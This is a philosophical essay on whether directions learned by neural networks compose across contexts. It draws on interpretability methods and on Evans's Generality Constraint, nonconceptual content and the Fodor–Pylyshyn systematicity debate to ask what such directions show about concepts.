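# Whether Learned Directions in Neural Networks Compose Across Contexts, and What This Shows About Concepts

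## Directions, contexts and the question

An artificial neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers often find that some property of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. There may be a direction for being red, for being a plural noun or for being a true statement. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a trained network does by examining its internal computations, use such directions to read what the network encodes and to alter its output. Philosophers are also interested, because a direction that a network used for red in every context would look rather like a concept of red.

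Suppose a network accepts both pictures and text. A researcher runs several thousand pictures of circles through it, half of them red, and finds a direction in its activations along which the red circles score higher than the rest. She labels the direction "red". The label goes beyond her evidence, since every picture she used showed a circle. The direction may or may not separate red squares from blue ones, or respond to the text caption "a red square". In the sentence "the butler's alibi was a red herring", the word "red" occurs but nothing is red. A direction for the colour should not respond to that sentence, while a direction for whatever goes with the word "red" should. She cannot determine from pictures of circles which of the two she has found.

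### How networks encode properties

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A language model computes one such list for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which the activations vary with some property. The dot product, *w·h*, measures how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *w*. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

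Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, which depends on the token but not on its neighbours. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector contains from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

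Some of those layers contain attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. A head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, takes the weighted sum of what it reads from their residual streams, and writes the result into the stream of the current token. In most language models a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. The vector at "red" is therefore the same in "it was a red square" and "it was a red herring", so we have to look at a later token to find out whether the model separates the colour from the idiom.

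A feature is a property of the input that researchers claim a network encodes, usually as a direction. This definition is loose, and attempts to make it more precise have had problems. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, so do odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has discovered that nobody understands yet. They tentatively chose a third definition, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a single neuron, and acknowledged that it was slightly circular.

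The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions. In the version that Elhage and colleagues give, each feature *i* has its own direction *wᵢ*, and when several features are present with strengths *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, the activation is

*h* = *x₁w₁* + *x₂w₂* + …

In this picture, a red circle yields the "red" vector plus the "circle" vector, and a red square reuses the same "red" vector. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, so the strength of "red" can depend on the pixels in a complicated way. The same paper separates linearity from decomposability, which requires that the meaning of one feature not depend on the values of the others. Decomposability matters most for context, and the formula does not guarantee it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) explains why by treating the strength *xᵢ* as a function of the input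 that specifies when the network uses direction *wᵢ*, and so acts as a kind of definition. The direction alone is a list of numbers. If its strength tracks red among circles and something else among captions, the direction has no single meaning across the two, even if the vectors still add.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network the hypothesis covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form is hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any feature that turns out not to be linear was not one of the "some". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)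 calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not fully orthogonal. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way interfere with one another. If two directions meet at 88 degrees, a feature present at strength 1 shows up along the other direction at about 0.035. That is harmless by itself, but twenty such features at once could add up to 0.7. The scheme works as long as few features are present together, so an unusual combination of properties could in principle disturb the reading of each one.

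Researchers have three main tools for finding and testing directions. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of grammatical number. Researchers collect activations for sentences whose subject is known to be singular or plural, train the probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes *w·h* + *b*, so its weights *w* are themselves a direction. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the network runs, to test whether the output changes as expected from the vector's label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its training doesn't specify which properties to find, so researchers label the directions afterwards, mostly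 by inspecting the inputs on which each is most active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls these learned directions "latents" and reserves "feature" for the property that the network operates on. The distinction is useful because a latent may not encode any feature.

### Four kinds of context

Context here means whatever varies while the property being tested stays fixed. Four kinds of variation matter, and they test a direction in different ways.

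In the mildest change of context, only the properties that accompany a concept vary. For example, red might appear on squares instead of circles, or on large things instead of small ones, but still in pictures. The additive formula makes its most direct prediction about this kind of change.

Replacing an image of a red square with the caption "a red square" changes the format, and translating the caption into French changes the language. These inputs share almost no surface features, so a direction that still works after such a change cannot be tracking pixels or spelling. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can drift between languages and between layers.

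Place in a conversation varies when a user asks a question at the start and again, in the same words, after twenty turns, so that only the preceding text differs. By then the user and the model may have agreed to call red things blue, or the model may have taken on a role in a story.

The grammatical role of "red" varies between "the square is red", "the red square" and "red is a warm colour". Roles also vary when two things trade places, as in "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry", the pair Millière and Buckner use to explain systematicity, the tie between related abilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the linear representation hypothesis as a sum of one vector per concept. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so if the concepts are just Jerry, Paul and loving, the two sentences have the same representation. A network that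 distinguishes them must also encode the roles. It might use one vector for Paul as lover and another for Paul as beloved. A direction for Paul found using sentences where he is the subject could then fail in sentences where he is the object.

A direction can work in one kind of new context and fail in another. A "red" direction learned from circles might work on squares but not on captions. A direction that picks out the word for red in six languages might not show which of two shapes is red. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from a real model. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, and it also worked on similar questions about new subjects. But after they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers,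 the false answers lay further along the probe's "factual" direction than the true ones.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation should name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the distribution of inputs, *D*. The feature is linearly represented over *D* if there are weights *w* and an offset *b* for which the average error of *w·h* + *b* on inputs drawn from *D* stays within a stated tolerance. If *D* contains only circles, the claim covers only circles. One can then ask whether any weights read red from squares, and separately whether the weights fitted to circles do. Training a new probe on squares answers only the first question, and the probe could succeed with a direction unrelated to the one found for circles. Claiming that the direction is the *same* requires transfer, meaning that the probe or steering vector succeeds in a context other than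 the one it came from.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. If a probe can read red from an activation, the information is there, but later layers may not use it. Testing whether they do requires intervening and observing the output. Each kind of context therefore needs two tests, one of whether the direction can still be read and one of whether it still has its effect.

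### Two questions

The empirical question is whether directions recombine. They do if, for example, the direction found for red in one setting still marks red and has the same effect when red appears with other properties, in other formats, later in a conversation and in other grammatical roles. Experiments can answer this question, at least for a given model and property.

The philosophical question is what would follow about concepts if learned directions did compose across contexts. Many philosophers tie having a concept to being able to recombine it in thought. Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint requires that whoever can think that *a* is F can also think that *b* is F and that *a* is G, for every other thing and property they can think about. Reusable directions might underlie such an ability, but measuring a probe's accuracy cannot settle whether having those directions would amount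 to having the ability.

Interpretability researchers speak of "concepts" all the time, but this doesn't settle whether networks have concepts, because the researchers use the word in a much weaker sense. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), which sets out the usual practice, describes a concept as the difference between the activations for two inputs that vary in a single respect, such as "king" and "queen", or as the weights of a linear probe. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, observe that the field lacks a principled definition and propose defining a concept as a set of data points. These are reasonable working definitions. On any of them, though, saying that a network has learned the concept of red means that its activations sort certain inputs in a certain way, and a philosopher could accept that while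 doubting that the network has concepts.

The label given to a direction can also be inaccurate or ambiguous. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99 per cent. Black or white was the obvious label for a human observer, but it fitted the activations poorly. Studies can also use the same label for different things. In one, "gender" means the change from "king" to "queen", and in another it means bias in sentences about nurses.

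A direction's label can be accurate and still mislead readers about which concepts a model has. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of sycophancy, for which researchers have reported a direction. Sycophancy is on the face of it a disposition to behave in a certain way, so a model, like a person, can flatter without having the concept of sycophancy. Even if the direction produces the flattery, the model may not be able to think about flattery.

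Carrying information and guiding behaviour are also not enough to make a direction a concept. A sorting machine on a packing line detects redness in apples of every size and variety and opens a gate accordingly. Its signal for red combines freely with its signal for size, yet hardly anyone would say the machine has the concept of red.

The best case for a closer link comes from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They require much more of a direction than a label. Their main example is a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active for photographs of the bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages, and it reaches its strongest values only when the bridge is present. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model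 claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz add that training may give such a feature the function of representing the bridge, so that its activity in the wrong place would count as an error. They conclude that, on some theories of concepts, these properties support a real comparison with human concepts.

That is a serious argument, and the sorting machine is not a full answer to it, because the machine handles one narrow kind of input while the feature unifies a great variety. But the requirements apply to one feature at a time. None of them requires that a model that can represent the bridge as orange and a ship as grey also be able to represent the bridge as grey, which is the sort of ability the Generality Constraint is about.

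## What philosophers require of a concept

### The Generality Constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposes the Generality Constraint as a condition on having a thought at all. If Anna can think that the bridge is orange, she must also be able to think that it has any other property she has a conception of, such as being grey or being for sale. Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) that this wording gives only half of what Evans meant. Elsewhere in the book, he places each thought at the intersection of two series. One keeps the object fixed and changes the property (the bridge is orange, the bridge is grey), and the other keeps the property fixed and changes the object (the bridge is orange, the ship is orange). Anna must be able to think the thoughts in both series.

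Evans based the constraint on his view of what thoughts are. Thinking that John is happy has something in common with thinking that Harry is happy, and something else in common with thinking that John is sad. Evans preferred to explain these similarities in terms of abilities, rather than by supposing that thoughts are like sentences in the head that share a word. To think that John is happy is to exercise two abilities together, the ability to think about John and the ability to think of something as happy. Someone who thinks that Harry is happy exercises the second ability again.

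The constraint follows from this. If Anna can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad, she can think about Harry, and she can think of something as happy. Thinking that Harry is happy requires only these two abilities, so she can think that too. If she couldn't, we would have reason to doubt that she had really thought that John is happy, because whatever she was doing did not draw on a general ability to think of things as happy.

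The step that most needs defence is the one from having two abilities to being able to exercise them together. Someone who can juggle and can ride a unicycle may still be unable to do both at once. Evans would have to answer that thinking of something as happy can't interfere with thinking about Harry, because it is an ability to do something with whatever one is already thinking about. That is plausible for adult humans, but less obvious for an animal or a network that has one mechanism for faces and another for fruit.

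### A hundred sentences

For Evans, it matters how a thinker comes to have all these thoughts. Two thinkers could manage the same combinations, one by using the same abilities across different thoughts and the other without such shared abilities. He had already described such a pair in his 1981 paper "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge".

*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) describes an imaginary language with ten names, *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, and ten predicates, *F*, *G*, *H* and so on. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *F* means "is bald", so the sentence that joins them means that John is bald. The paper sets out two theories that assign the right meaning to every sentence. The first has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The second has 21. Ten state what each name stands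 for, ten state what a thing must be like for each predicate to be true of it, and the last states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing named.

Suppose one speaker knows the language by the list of 100 and another by the rules for words. Both understand all 100 sentences, so testing them on what the sentences mean won't tell them apart. Evans still thought there was a fact about which theory each speaker tacitly knew. He took tacit knowledge of a theory to be a set of dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning lasting states of the speaker that cause the responses. The list speaker has 100 such states, one for each sentence, while the rule speaker has 20, one for each word. The rule speaker uses two of these states to understand any sentence, and each state contributes to her understanding of ten sentences.

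This difference affects how much teaching each speaker needs. Suppose both speakers learn the ten sentences that contain *a* and the ten that contain *F*, which makes 19 because one sentence contains both. The rule speaker has now met every word and can understand the remaining 81 sentences without further teaching, while the list speaker still has to learn them one by one. If the language gains an eleventh name, the rule speaker can understand all ten new sentences after learning one of them, but the list speaker has to learn all ten.

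The two speakers also differ in what they lose when illness or forgetting destroys a single state. The list speaker loses one sentence and keeps 99, while the rule speaker loses all ten sentences that contain the affected word. If the rule speaker loses both *a* and *F*, she loses 19 sentences. A patient who lost exactly those 19 would be very hard to describe as a list speaker, because 19 separate states would have had to fail together by chance.

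Researchers can run both tests more cleanly on a neural network than on a person. They can leave chosen combinations out of the training data and see whether the network handles them anyway, and they can remove a direction and see which combinations the network then handles worse. But Wright raises two difficulties that apply to networks as much as to speakers.

One concerns what the evidence supports. Suppose that damage to a single state does wipe out a speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *a*. A defender of the list could keep all 100 axioms and add that one physical state happens to be involved in understanding those ten sentences. This causal claim fits the data as well as the second theory does. So the data show that the ten abilities have a common cause, but not that this cause represents John. Martin Davies tried to narrow the gap between these two claims by also looking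 at how speakers revise what they know.

The other difficulty is that the second theory has 21 axioms, but Evans assigned the speaker only 20 states. He defined tacit knowledge of what *a* stands for as a disposition to judge sentences containing *a* correctly, given tacit knowledge of the predicates. Each of the 20 dispositions therefore already includes the ability to combine, and the rule of combination adds nothing. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) makes this explicit with a third theory, which has no general rule and in which the axiom for each predicate specifies what results from attaching that predicate to a name. The patterns of learning and loss described above are the same for the second and third theories. In a network, the corresponding question is whether one operation combines any property with any object, or whether each property has its own way of combining.

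Evans denied that the rule speaker's 20 states are beliefs. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. The rat's state, which we might call a belief that the food is poisonous, only makes it avoid the food. A person with that belief may keep the food from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. Like the rat's state, the rule speaker's state for *a* has a single use. It contributes to her understanding of sentences containing *a*, and no change in her desires would put it to another use. For this reason Evans held that she need not have the concepts that theorists use to describe the state, such as the concept of a name's denotation. She does have the concepts of John and of baldness, because she understands the sentences. But a system can show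 the right pattern of learning and loss through states that are not themselves conceptual, which limits what the same pattern could establish about a network.

### How strong is the constraint?

Philosophers have put the Generality Constraint to different uses. Evans meant it as a condition on theories of human thought, and assumed that humans think. Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp have used it as a criterion for deciding which creatures have conceptual thought, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a closely related principle to argue that the mind is not a neural network. Anyone who applies the constraint to a language model is using it as a criterion, so its exact strength matters. Clapp and Duhau show that Evans's wording leaves this strength open because it doesn't settle what counts as an ability, what counts as entertaining a thought, or which substitutions the thinker must manage.

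Anna is able to have a thought if she would have it under certain conditions, but it is unclear how far those conditions may differ from her actual situation. We make allowances for people who are tired or distracted. If a language model handles a combination only after seeing three examples of it in the prompt, it has the ability only if we read those conditions generously.

Evans held that entertaining a thought means knowing what it would be for the thought to be true, but it could mean something much less. Clapp and Duhau compare "Obama passed the health care bill" with "The health care bill passed Obama". Any speaker of English can tell that the second sentence is grammatical, but few could say, without a context, what would make it true. If entertaining a thought requires knowing its truth conditions, then ordinary people often fail the constraint, as Charles Travis has objected. Requiring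 only that they recognise a well-formed sentence would let them pass easily, but a program that checks grammar would pass too.

Most of the argument has been about substitutions. Evans added a proviso that the predicate must be of a suitable category for its subject. Under this proviso, someone who can think that two is prime and that Caesar is bald need not be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. In 2004 Camp argued against any such restriction. She argued first that many of these odd sentences have inferential roles. If Caesar is a prime number, then some number crossed the Rubicon, and Caesar is divisible only by himself and one. She also argued that hearers rely on such inferences to interpret metaphors. Someone who hears that life is a walking shadow works out what would follow if it were one, and picks the consequences that fit. Camp saw no good reason to deny that a sentence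 has truth conditions if people can draw and use its consequences. She concluded that competent thinkers can grasp such thoughts, and ought to be able to.

Camp's opponents reply that "Caesar is a prime number" is nonsense, so it expresses no thought that anyone could be faulted for failing to grasp. The dispute depends partly on why such sentences sound wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* lists syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations. A pragmatic explanation suits Camp best, because it allows the sentence to express a perfectly good thought that hardly anyone has reason to assert. Denials also favor her side, since "Caesar is not a prime number" seems true, and it is hard to see how it could be if the sentence it denies expresses nothing.

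Category mistakes are attractive test cases for networks because they are rare in ordinary text, so a model that handles them well is less likely to be repeating combinations from its training. But if a model fails on them, a follower of Evans can say that the constraint never covered those cases.

Philosophers disagree about how many combinations a thinker must be able to entertain, even when only sensible ones count. Evans's official answer was all of them, though he conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that human thought only roughly meets. Carruthers requires only some. *The generality of particular thought* also argues for a weaker version over a strong one. Clapp and Duhau observe that weakening the constraint makes humans more likely to satisfy it but makes satisfying it less significant. If a few recombinations are enough, even the apple-sorting machine passes, so a weak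 version would need to be combined with other requirements to exclude the machine.

### Requirements besides recombination

One proposed requirement is that a concept must be usable when the thing it represents is absent. The sorting machine signals red only while a red apple is in front of the sensor, whereas a shopper can think about red apples at home while writing a list. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, made this kind of stimulus independence part of the ability that the Generality Constraint demands, so a creature that can think a thought must be able to think it without any particular stimulus to prompt it. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, notes that psychologists have mostly studied how people categorise things, because participants in an experiment can respond to a stimulus. But people also use concepts to work out what to do or what is the case when nothing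 in front of them prompts the thought. Probing studies of networks have the same bias, because researchers usually feed in something red and look for a trace of red in the activations.

Everything a language model does begins with an input, so no language model can meet the strictest version of the requirement. A fairer version is that the model must be able to use a property that its input neither shows nor names. For example, the question "What colour do you get if you mix white with the colour of a ripe tomato?" does not contain the word "red". A model that answered "pink" by first working out that a ripe tomato is red would meet this version, but one that had memorised the answer would not.

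Quilty-Dunn rejects stimulus independence as a condition on concepts. On this view, which goes back to Fodor, a concept is a certain sort of representation, and having one requires no particular mental ability. Perceptual representations of objects can therefore be conceptual even in creatures that cannot yet use them in inference. If this is right, what a network can do with a representation would be at best indirect evidence about whether it is a concept. Direct evidence would have to come from the representation's structure.

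Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) ties concepts to inference. It identifies a concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. In the clearest case, conjunction, the thinker must find it compelling to infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* together with *q*, and to infer either part from "*p* and *q*", without needing a further reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how such a pattern of inference could determine what a word stands for. We assign the word the meaning on which the inferences preserve truth. A word used in this way could not mean "or", because inferring *p* from "*p* or *q*" can lead from a truth to a falsehood.

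Concepts applied through the senses need a link to perception as well. On Peacocke's account, part of what makes a concept the concept *square* is that a thinker may judge that a thing is square because it looks square to her. The concept *red* would presumably involve both a similar link to experience and inferences such as the one from "it is red" to "it is coloured". The sorting machine has something like the link to experience, but it makes none of the inferences.

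Conceptual atomists deny that any such pattern is necessary. According to *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020), atomism allows the concept of a watch to play almost any role in a person's beliefs and inferences, however bizarre. Someone convinced that watches are living creatures could still have the concept and simply be wrong about watches. Atomists often add that a concept gets its content from causal relations that carry information about the things it refers to. But they tend to make an exception for logical concepts, so a researcher who wants an inferential test that both camps would accept should test "and" or "not" before "red".

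The causal part of atomism leads to a further requirement, that a concept can be applied correctly or incorrectly. If a state represented whatever causes it, it could never be mistaken. A white ball under a red lamp can cause the state we were calling "red", so the ball would be one of the things the state represents, and the state would be correct. Something other than a concept's actual causes must therefore determine what it applies to. When a network's "red" direction is active for an orange sunset, the network may be misapplying *red*, or it may be correctly applying a broader category that includes orange. We can't tell which from the strength of the activation. Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" result poses the same problem. The direction they labelled "factual" may encode truth and have been misapplied, or it may encode something like the answer that the conversation calls for,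 in which case only the label was wrong.

Beckmann and Queloz look to training for the missing standard. We could also look at how the system treats its own errors. A person who called the ball red takes it back when she notices the lamp. If a network learned about the lighting and then revised both its answer and whatever it had concluded from that answer, it would show some sensitivity to the difference between being red and seeming red.

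### Representation without concepts

A direction that fails these requirements may still represent something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), a state has nonconceptual content if it can represent the world even though its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. A report of a belief should use only concepts that the believer has. For example, if someone believes that her car is in the driveway, it would be wrong to report her belief in terms of particle physics, even if physics describes the same situation, because that is not how she thinks of it. Defenders of nonconceptual content hold that this rule does not apply to every state that represents something.

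Evans introduced the idea of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference*. He held that the information the senses deliver is nonconceptual, and that it becomes conscious only when it is input to a system that thinks and applies concepts. Later writers have mostly applied the idea to conscious experience, a considerable change from his view. They invoke it in three domains.

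The best-known argument about perception starts from colour. Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Most people can see that two very similar red chips differ, though they have no concept for either shade, so their experience seems more finely grained than their concepts. John McDowell replied that they do have suitable concepts, which they can express by pointing and saying "that shade". His critics answered that people can distinguish shades they cannot recognise even a moment later, whereas a concept must be reusable after the sample has gone. Sean Kelly named this requirement the re-identification condition. Philippe Chuard denies that it is necessary for having a concept of this kind. The condition is close to stimulus independence, since it rules out as a concept any capacity that works only while the sample is present.

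Subpersonal states, which lie below the level of what a person believes or experiences, make up another domain. David Marr's theory of vision, for example, includes an early stage that registers "zero-crossings", a mathematical feature of changes in brightness. Hardly anyone who can see has the concept of a zero-crossing. The rules of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers are similar. Subpersonal states are distinctive because they are inferentially insulated, meaning that each has one function and does not interact with the person's beliefs. Being unconscious is not enough to make a state subpersonal, because most people's belief that the Earth goes round the Sun is unconscious most of the time, yet it is conceptual. The rule speaker's 20 states are subpersonal. Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller treat such insulation as both necessary and sufficient for nonconceptual content.

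The remaining domain is the minds of animals and human infants. A dog may see a brown tree in green grass much as we do, and if it has no concepts of trees or colours, its perception must represent the scene without them. Philosophers have disagreed about whether a creature with no concepts at all could have nonconceptual content. Peacocke argued in 1992 that it could not. José Luis Bermúdez argued that it could, and by 2002 Peacocke had come to agree with him. If Peacocke's earlier position were correct, we could not say that a network without any concepts still has nonconceptual content.

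Richard Heck pointed out in 2000 that many of these arguments conflate two claims. The first, about states, is that beliefs depend on concepts but perceptual states do not. For example, nobody can believe that a chip is a certain shade without a concept of that shade. The second, about contents, is that what a perception represents is different in kind from what a belief represents. The second claim does not obviously follow from the first. If a content is just the set of possible worlds in which things are as represented, as Robert Stalnaker thinks, then a perception and a belief could have the same content even though only the belief requires its bearer to have the relevant concepts.

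Bermúdez objects that the state view doesn't explain why beliefs require concepts and perceptions do not. The natural explanation is that they have different kinds of content. A defender of the state view could say that the two play different roles in the mind, but would then need to explain why only one of those roles requires concepts. Josefa Toribio argues that a description of what a creature represents should be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, which depends on its capacities. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute conceptual contents to a creature that has no conceptual capacities. On her argument, a conclusion about states implies a conclusion about contents. The dispute is still open, and Laura Duhau has defended Heck's distinction against such arguments.

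The outcome affects what experiments on networks can establish. Most of them test abilities, such as whether a model can handle red squares after training on red circles. If Bermúdez or Toribio is right, a finding about what a model can do bears directly on the kind of content it has. If the distinction holds, a model could lack the concept of red even though one of its directions had exactly the same content as a person's belief about red. Even then, evidence about recombination may support conclusions about content. Heck later used the Generality Constraint to argue that beliefs and perceptions differ in content, and Jacob Beck has argued that analog representations of magnitude are nonconceptual because they do not recombine freely.

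In 1990, Adrian Cussins connected neural networks with the nonconceptual content of experience, which he explained in terms of abilities. On such an account, hearing a sound as coming from the left might consist largely in being ready to turn that way, which takes no concept of left. Cussins thought that this description of the person went naturally with a connectionist description of the machinery underneath, one that describes it as a network of simple connected units. Such networks are the ancestors of today's models. His proposal makes nonconceptual content the natural first hypothesis about what a network represents, so someone who claims that a learned direction is a concept has to show that it meets further requirements.

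### What a test would have to show

The requirements call for different evidence, and a network could meet some of them without meeting others.

1. Under the Generality Constraint, the network must handle the combinations of the objects and properties it can represent, including combinations absent from its training data. The researcher has to decide beforehand how many combinations are enough, whether category mistakes are among them, and whether handling a sentence means accepting it as grammatical or tracking what would make it true.

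2. If thoughts that share a part must exercise a common ability, the same internal state has to contribute to every combination that contains a given property. Removing that state should damage all of those combinations and spare the rest. Teaching the network one new name should let it use the name with every predicate it already knows.

3. Stimulus independence requires the direction for a property to become active, and to influence the output, when the input neither shows nor names the property but the task depends on it.

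4. On an inferential account, altering the direction must alter the conclusions that depend on the property. A model steered from "green" towards "red" should stop concluding that the apple is unripe, as well as producing the word "red" more often.

5. For there to be correct and incorrect application, something other than the inputs that happen to activate the direction must determine what it represents, so that some of its activations count as errors.

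6. If insulated states are nonconceptual, the direction must be available for many purposes, and its effect must vary with the network's other states and goals. The same encoding of "poisonous" should help a model to warn one character in a story and to write a convincing lie for another.

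## What it means for vectors to compose

To find out whether a network reuses one state for red in every combination, we have to know what it means for that state to be part of a combination. The written word "red" is physically part of both "red circle" and "red square". But a network's activation for a red circle is a single list of numbers, possibly with no section that corresponds to red. Philosophers and cognitive scientists began arguing about this problem in the 1980s, when networks were small, and their distinctions still apply to much larger ones.

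### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. The paper compared this view with what it called Classical theories, which hold that the mind works with symbols much as a digital computer does. Both sides agreed that the mind represents the world but disagreed about how its representations relate to one another. In a connectionist network, the only basic relation between representations is causal, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in another. In a Classical system, one representation can also be part of another.

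Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. The same operation derives "A" from "A&B" and "A∨B∨C" from "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites another node labelled "A". Although the label "A&B" contains the letter A, the first node doesn't contain the second, and the machine would run in exactly the same way if the labels were swapped. Similarly, when an interpretability researcher labels a latent "red circle", the two words in the label are not evidence that the latent has two parts.

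Spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense either. They counted a part as a constituent only if it represents something at the same level as the whole. The pattern for "red circle" may have a thousand units as parts, but a single unit may represent neither red nor circles.

Their dilemma concerns systematicity. A Classical theory can explain why anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", since the two thoughts have the same parts and the same construction. If a network has no such parts, it could handle both sentences or only one, so it doesn't explain why the two abilities go together in people. If it does have such parts, and operations that respond to how they are arranged, then it is a Classical system implemented in a network. Connectionism would then explain how the mind is implemented but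 add nothing new about thought. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, observes that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not discuss this charge of mere implementation in their article, presumably because it follows from their definition of "Classical".

Large language models have revived the dilemma. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) points out that these models write complex grammatical sentences and original computer programs, which many people thought required compositional processing, although their designers did not build in the structures that guarantee it in a symbol system. The paper uses "compositionality" to mean that the parts of a complex expression, and the way they combine, determine its meaning. It distinguishes claims about meanings from claims about how people work meanings out. Evans's list speaker knows a compositional language but does not work out the meanings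 of expressions from their parts. Similarly, activations can fit a compositional formula even if nothing in the network uses the parts.

### Coffee in a cup

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, agreed that mental states have constituents but denied that a constituent has to be the same in every context. His example came from Pylyshyn, who had suggested in a 1984 debate that one could extract a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the activation for a cup without coffee from the activation for a cup with coffee.

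Suppose the units for a cup with coffee stand for features such as hot liquid, brown liquid with a flat top, burnt smell, brown liquid touching porcelain, and upright container with a handle. Subtracting the empty cup removes the container with its handle. The remaining features represent coffee only as it is in a cup, and some of them, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, belong to neither coffee nor cups alone. Subtracting the can from a can with coffee, or the tree from a tree with coffee, gives a different vector each time, because coffee in a can is usually a dry powder and coffee on a tree is a berry.

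Smolensky concluded that a network has a family of overlapping coffee vectors instead of one. Because the vectors overlap, the network treats coffee in similar ways wherever it occurs, so they serve roughly the same function as identical copies of a symbol in a Classical system. He also argued that context changes the internal structure of a symbol in a network, whereas in a written expression the context is the other symbols around it, which don't change its shape.

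Smolensky chose these features by hand, so the example shows only that a network could represent coffee this way. If he had chosen features like "contains caffeine" and "made from roasted beans", subtraction would have given the same result for a cup and a flask. Researchers therefore need to check in each trained network whether constituents shift with context, and the answer may differ between coffee and red.

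If they do shift, the explanation of systematicity becomes less secure. Two overlapping Paul vectors, one for Paul as lover and one for Paul as beloved, might support something close to the single ability Evans wanted. But the overlap alone wouldn't guarantee that a network able to form one vector could also form the other.

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991; first published in 1990) replied to Smolensky's more formal proposal. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* offered the tensor product as a general way to encode which value belongs to which variable. As Aydede explains the objection, Fodor and McLaughlin stipulated that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it occurs every time the other does. The constituents of a tensor product do not literally occur in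 it, so Fodor and McLaughlin argued that these constituents cannot cause anything and that no operation can respond to them. They also accused Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. The phrase "a sentence with three words", for example, represents something with three words but has five.

Their case also set a standard for explanation, which Hadley describes as resting on a general principle of nomological necessity, or what must happen as a matter of law. People don't merely happen to be systematic, so an explanation has to show why a system of that kind could hardly fail to be. Exhibiting a network that happens to be systematic isn't enough. Hadley doubted that any connectionist system of the time would do better than Smolensky's by this standard. It is still hard for trained networks to meet, because finding that one model reuses its red vector doesn't explain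 why it does, or show whether another training run would give the same result.

Aydede says that Fodor and McLaughlin gave little argument for the claim about causes beyond asking how else an operation could respond to structure. But a network's later layers respond to the whole activation, and they can respond differently to two activations that differ only in the colour they represent, even if neither contains a separate symbol for colour.

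### Composition without literal parts

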